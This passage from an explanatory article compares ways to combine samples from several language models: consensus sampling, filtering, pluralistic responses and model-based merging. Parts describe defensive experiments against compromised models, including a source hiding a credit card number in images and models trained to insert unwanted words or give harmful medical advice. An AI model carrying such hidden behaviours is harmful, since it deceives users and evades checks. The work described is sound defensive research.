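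Kalai and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for any set $U$ of unsafe outputs, even if nobody can say which outputs belong to it. Let $q(U)$ be the probability that the program returns an unsafe output, and let $m(U)$ be the average probability of an unsafe output among the $s$ models least likely to produce one. Then

$$q(U) \le R\,m(U)$$

In a single round, the chance of returning a particular output is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models assign to it. This can't exceed the average over any group of $s$ models, including the safest group. Summing over all unsafe outputs gives the bound for one round, and allowing $R$ rounds multiplies that bound by at most $R$.

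If the two safest models each produce something unsafe once in a million outputs, five rounds produce something unsafe at most five times in a million, whatever the third model does. The guarantee is of little use when even the safest models fail often. In a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) gives the example of models that people can trick into misbehaving about 5% of the time. Multiplying that risk by ten would make the bound useless.

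The guarantee covers unsafe outputs but not the proportions of the safe ones. If the third model always answered A instead of C, the accepted outputs would split 64–36 in favour of A, although both trusted models give B at least as often as A.

Consensus sampling also can't replace a vote over samples from a single model, because its protection comes from models that fail in different ways. If all $k$ distributions are the same, the acceptance probability is always one, and the program returns an ordinary single draw with the usual risks.

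But the safe models also have to resemble one another, or the program will keep abstaining. Their overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any of them gives. For the first two models in the example it is 0.4 + 0.5, or 0.9. With three models, two of them safe, the chance of abstaining is at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{overlap}}{2}\right)^R$$

For an overlap of 0.9 and five rounds, this gives the same 5% as before. For an overlap of 0.2, five rounds give 59%, and getting below 1% would take 44 rounds. Using that many rounds would also weaken the safety guarantee to 44 times the safe models' average risk.

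Long texts may hardly overlap, because small differences in wording or punctuation multiply over many tokens. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas.

An experiment tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with the model Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources were ordinary samples from the model, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, whereas picking a source at random would do so a third of the time. Its abstention rate was 37% with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four.

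This was an easy case because both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third source gave zero probability to any image but its own. The formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and about 6% here, and the results are consistent with that, given how few prompts there were.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports much more abstention. In simulations where unsafe models were a minority, consensus sampling abstained 72% of the time. The paper proposes a variant that, instead of abstaining after the last round, returns one of the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance. This raised the share of requests answered by a safe model from 20% to 83%, but also raised the share answered by an unsafe model from about 8% to 17%.

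Another way to abstain less is to look for agreement on each token. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) trained two models to begin every response with an unwanted word, different for each model, and to end it with a joke. Consensus sampling on whole responses abstained on all 64 requests, because almost every response opened with a word that the other model would not use.

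The researchers then took the lower of the two models' probabilities for each possible next token, rescaled these values to add up to one, and drew a token from the resulting distribution. This produced the joke in 305 of 320 responses and never produced the unwanted words.

Changing the quorum, the number of models that must support a token, makes this rule stricter or looser. In the example with answers A, B and C, a quorum of two gives the same 44–56 split as consensus sampling and never abstains. But a quorum fails when enough models share a fault. In a test with four models and a quorum of three, harmful medical advice appeared in 1 of 80 responses when one model had learned to give it and in 36 of 80 when three had.

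Agreement between models can also reflect a shared error. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave the same answer on 85% of MATH-500 problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, they were right on only 77% of the questions where all four agreed.

### Filtering, then drawing once

When a program can recognise bad outputs, it can draw a sample, check it, and draw again if it fails. If $V$ is the set of outputs that pass a perfect check, the program returns an acceptable answer $a$ with probability

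$$\frac{p(a)}{\sum_{b \in V} p(b)}$$

The dinner app could check each suggestion's ingredients for peanuts and draw another suggestion if it finds any. Pasta would then make up 60% of dinners and curry 40%, which is their original ratio, and the app would need only 1.05 samples per dinner on average. A 15-sample vote among the suggestions that pass would raise pasta to 79%.

The program has to return the first sample that passes. Best-of-N would instead concentrate the answers on whatever the scorer likes most.

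An imperfect check lets some errors through and can distort the spread. If it misses one peanut dish in ten, peanuts still appear in about 0.5% of dinners. If it catches every peanut dish but wrongly rejects half of the curries, perhaps because it misclassifies another ingredient as peanuts, the split between pasta and curry becomes 75–25. A developer should measure both how many bad answers the check catches and how often it rejects each kind of good answer.

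How often a model gives an answer is a poor check on its correctness when there are many good answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) tested 31 programming tasks that each have several correct solutions which behave differently. A rule that accepted only solutions with a probability above 50% had a reliability of 12.5% with DeepSeek-V3. The paper's method accepted some solutions with a probability of only 7% and was more consistent across models, but with so few tasks its advantage wasn't statistically reliable.

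A filter can't catch a hidden message that no inspection can detect. For such cases, Kalai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having a small model write the answer while larger models supply short hints or decide whether the answer is valid. This assumes that the small model is unlikely to produce such messages.

### Presenting several answers at once

A program can return the distribution of answers instead of choosing one, either by reporting the counts or by asking the model for percentages. This keeps the proportions and lets the reader decide what to do with them. It works only for answers short enough to count or list, and rare errors stay in the list. Dropping every answer below 5% would remove many errors, but also any opinion that fewer than 5% of people hold.

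For longer answers, the model can write one response that presents several views, as Overton pluralism requires. Training models to follow instructions may already push them in this direction. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the original Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, drawing five samples for each. The original mostly answered yes or no, while the chat version mostly presented both sides and wrote responses about 11 times as long. The chat version's five samples also agreed with one another more often.

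Some of the variety that had appeared across samples now appeared within each response. A vote on whether the answer is "yes", "no" or "both" then does little harm, because a winning "both" response contains the two views. Lake and colleagues also found that the chat version had lost little of the useful information in the original model's responses. However, they relied on GPT-4 to judge usefulness, and Llama 2 is an old model.

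A response that presents several views usually leaves out how common each one is. "Some residents want a library and others want a pool" is true of both a 60–40 split and a 95–5 split.

It may also leave people out. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans to write their views on issues such as gun control and to rate how well eight models' responses represented them. The researchers grouped people who agreed with one another, and counted a viewpoint as covered by a response if the group holding it rated that response at least 4 out of 5 on average.

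| Response | Share of viewpoints covered | The same, weighted by how many people hold each |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 39% | 48% |
| Hypothetical response that satisfies one group | 17% | 52%, if it is the largest group |
| Best of the eight models for each viewpoint | 69% | 77% |

The second row shows the best a majority vote could do, which is to return the largest group's view in words that group accepts. This would cover far fewer viewpoints than the models did, but slightly more people. The last row suggests that combining responses from different models could cover much more, although nobody in the study rated a combined response.

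The study also compared coverage with political neutrality, using another group's ratings of seven of the models. The models whose responses covered more viewpoints tended to be rated less neutral, though seven models are too few to establish a general pattern. A bland centrist response can seem neutral while representing few people.

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish a response's coverage, the share of people's views that it includes, from its validity, the share of its views that people support. A response can cover every view and still include some that nobody holds, which lowers its validity. If people hold four views and a response lists five, three of which match, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 60%. Merging every sample into one response raises coverage but can lower validity, because merging also keeps the rare bad samples that a vote would have removed.

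Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to write such responses. They rewarded a response for matching more of the views in a reference list and for not repeating itself. Qwen2.5-3B's average coverage score was 46.7 after training, compared with 27.2 when they only asked the untrained model for several views. But neither reward falls if the model adds a distinct view that nobody supports, so this training doesn't directly protect validity.

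### Letting a model merge the samples

A language model can also read several samples and write a new answer from them. On mathematics, a model trained to do this can be more accurate than a majority vote. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to read eight solutions to a problem, correct their mistakes and combine their useful steps. They rewarded it only when its final answer was right.

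With solutions from Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025, single samples were right 35.7% of the time, a majority vote 45.9% and the trained model 50.0%. Without the extra training, the same model scored 44.9%, slightly less than the vote. The gain was largest when even the most common answer had few votes. The choice of training problems also affected accuracy. A model trained only on cases where the majority was wrong scored 46.1%. One trained on every case scored 46.7%, because easy cases then outnumbered hard ones.

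A merged answer can be right because the model used the samples or because it solved the problem from scratch. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) separated these possibilities by giving Qwen3-4B the same problems with and without four earlier solutions. The model had no special training in merging. The table shows how often each method was right on 60 competition problems.

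| Correct solutions among the four | Merging | Solving afresh | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

Reading the solutions made the results worse when all of them were wrong. When at least two were right, voting did better than merging, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Voting did poorly when only one solution was correct. Farmanfarmaian used the correct answers to sort the cases, which a program in ordinary use couldn't do, and the table doesn't show how common each case is.

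Wrong solutions can influence the merged answer. In another test, Farmanfarmaian replaced the final answer in some wrong solutions with a different wrong number, and the model became about seven percentage points more likely to give the new number. Merging therefore doesn't reliably remove bad samples the way a vote removes rare ones.

Merging is more useful when the answer is long or depends on evidence gathered in several runs. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports that a merging method beat majority voting on eight of nine sets of tasks. The exception was a set of multiple-choice medical questions, whose answers are easy to count. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) states that a model given only the final answers lacks the evidence behind them. Summarising each run first keeps some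 of that evidence, but it requires an extra model call per run and still loses detail.

None of these experiments measured whether merging preserves a range of opinions. A model trained to find one correct answer might choose one opinion even when the disagreement is real.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summaries of 3,000 written opinions about ten public questions. The summaries tended to leave out minority positions, and the order of the opinions affected the result. A developer who combines samples by summarizing them could ask the model to include each position and its share, then check the summary against the original counts.

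### Choosing a rule for the task

The best way to combine samples depends on what they represent and which errors matter. *KARL* (2026) recommends voting when answers fall into clear categories, such as a name or a number, and merging when the answer has to combine information from several runs. Tasks where the outputs are meant to vary need further distinctions.

One request may also need several rules. For the patient with chronic pain, a program could take a vote on each drug's safe dosage, filter out dangerous treatments, and present the remaining treatments in one response.

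Experiments that compare all these rules on the same varied tasks are hard to find, so the table combines arithmetic with results from separate studies.

| Task | Suitable rule | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with one correct answer that is easy to match | Majority vote | Repeats the model's most common error and hides doubt |
| Problem whose answer is long or combines several findings | A model that merges the samples | Wrong samples can mislead it |
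| Numerical estimate with a known penalty for errors | Mean or median, depending on the penalty | Hides the spread unless the program reports it separately |
| Random choice with set probabilities | One draw from a random-number generator, after a vote on the probabilities if they are in doubt | Needs a source of randomness outside the model |
| Recommendation for a person whose preferences are known | Majority vote with those preferences in every prompt | Becomes a stereotype if the description fits people who disagree |
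| Estimate of public opinion | The full distribution, stated directly or averaged over samples | Only as accurate as the model's knowledge of the public |
| Explanation of a disputed question | One response with several views | Loses proportions and may omit or invent views |
| Choice among many good answers, where a check can recognise bad ones | Filter, then draw once | An uneven check distorts the spread |
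| Choice among many good answers, where no check can recognise bad ones | Consensus sampling with different models | Frequent abstention and the loss of answers that only one model gives |
| Fact that the evidence doesn't settle | Combined probabilities, with abstention when errors are costly | Gives no definite answer, and the probabilities may be badly calibrated |
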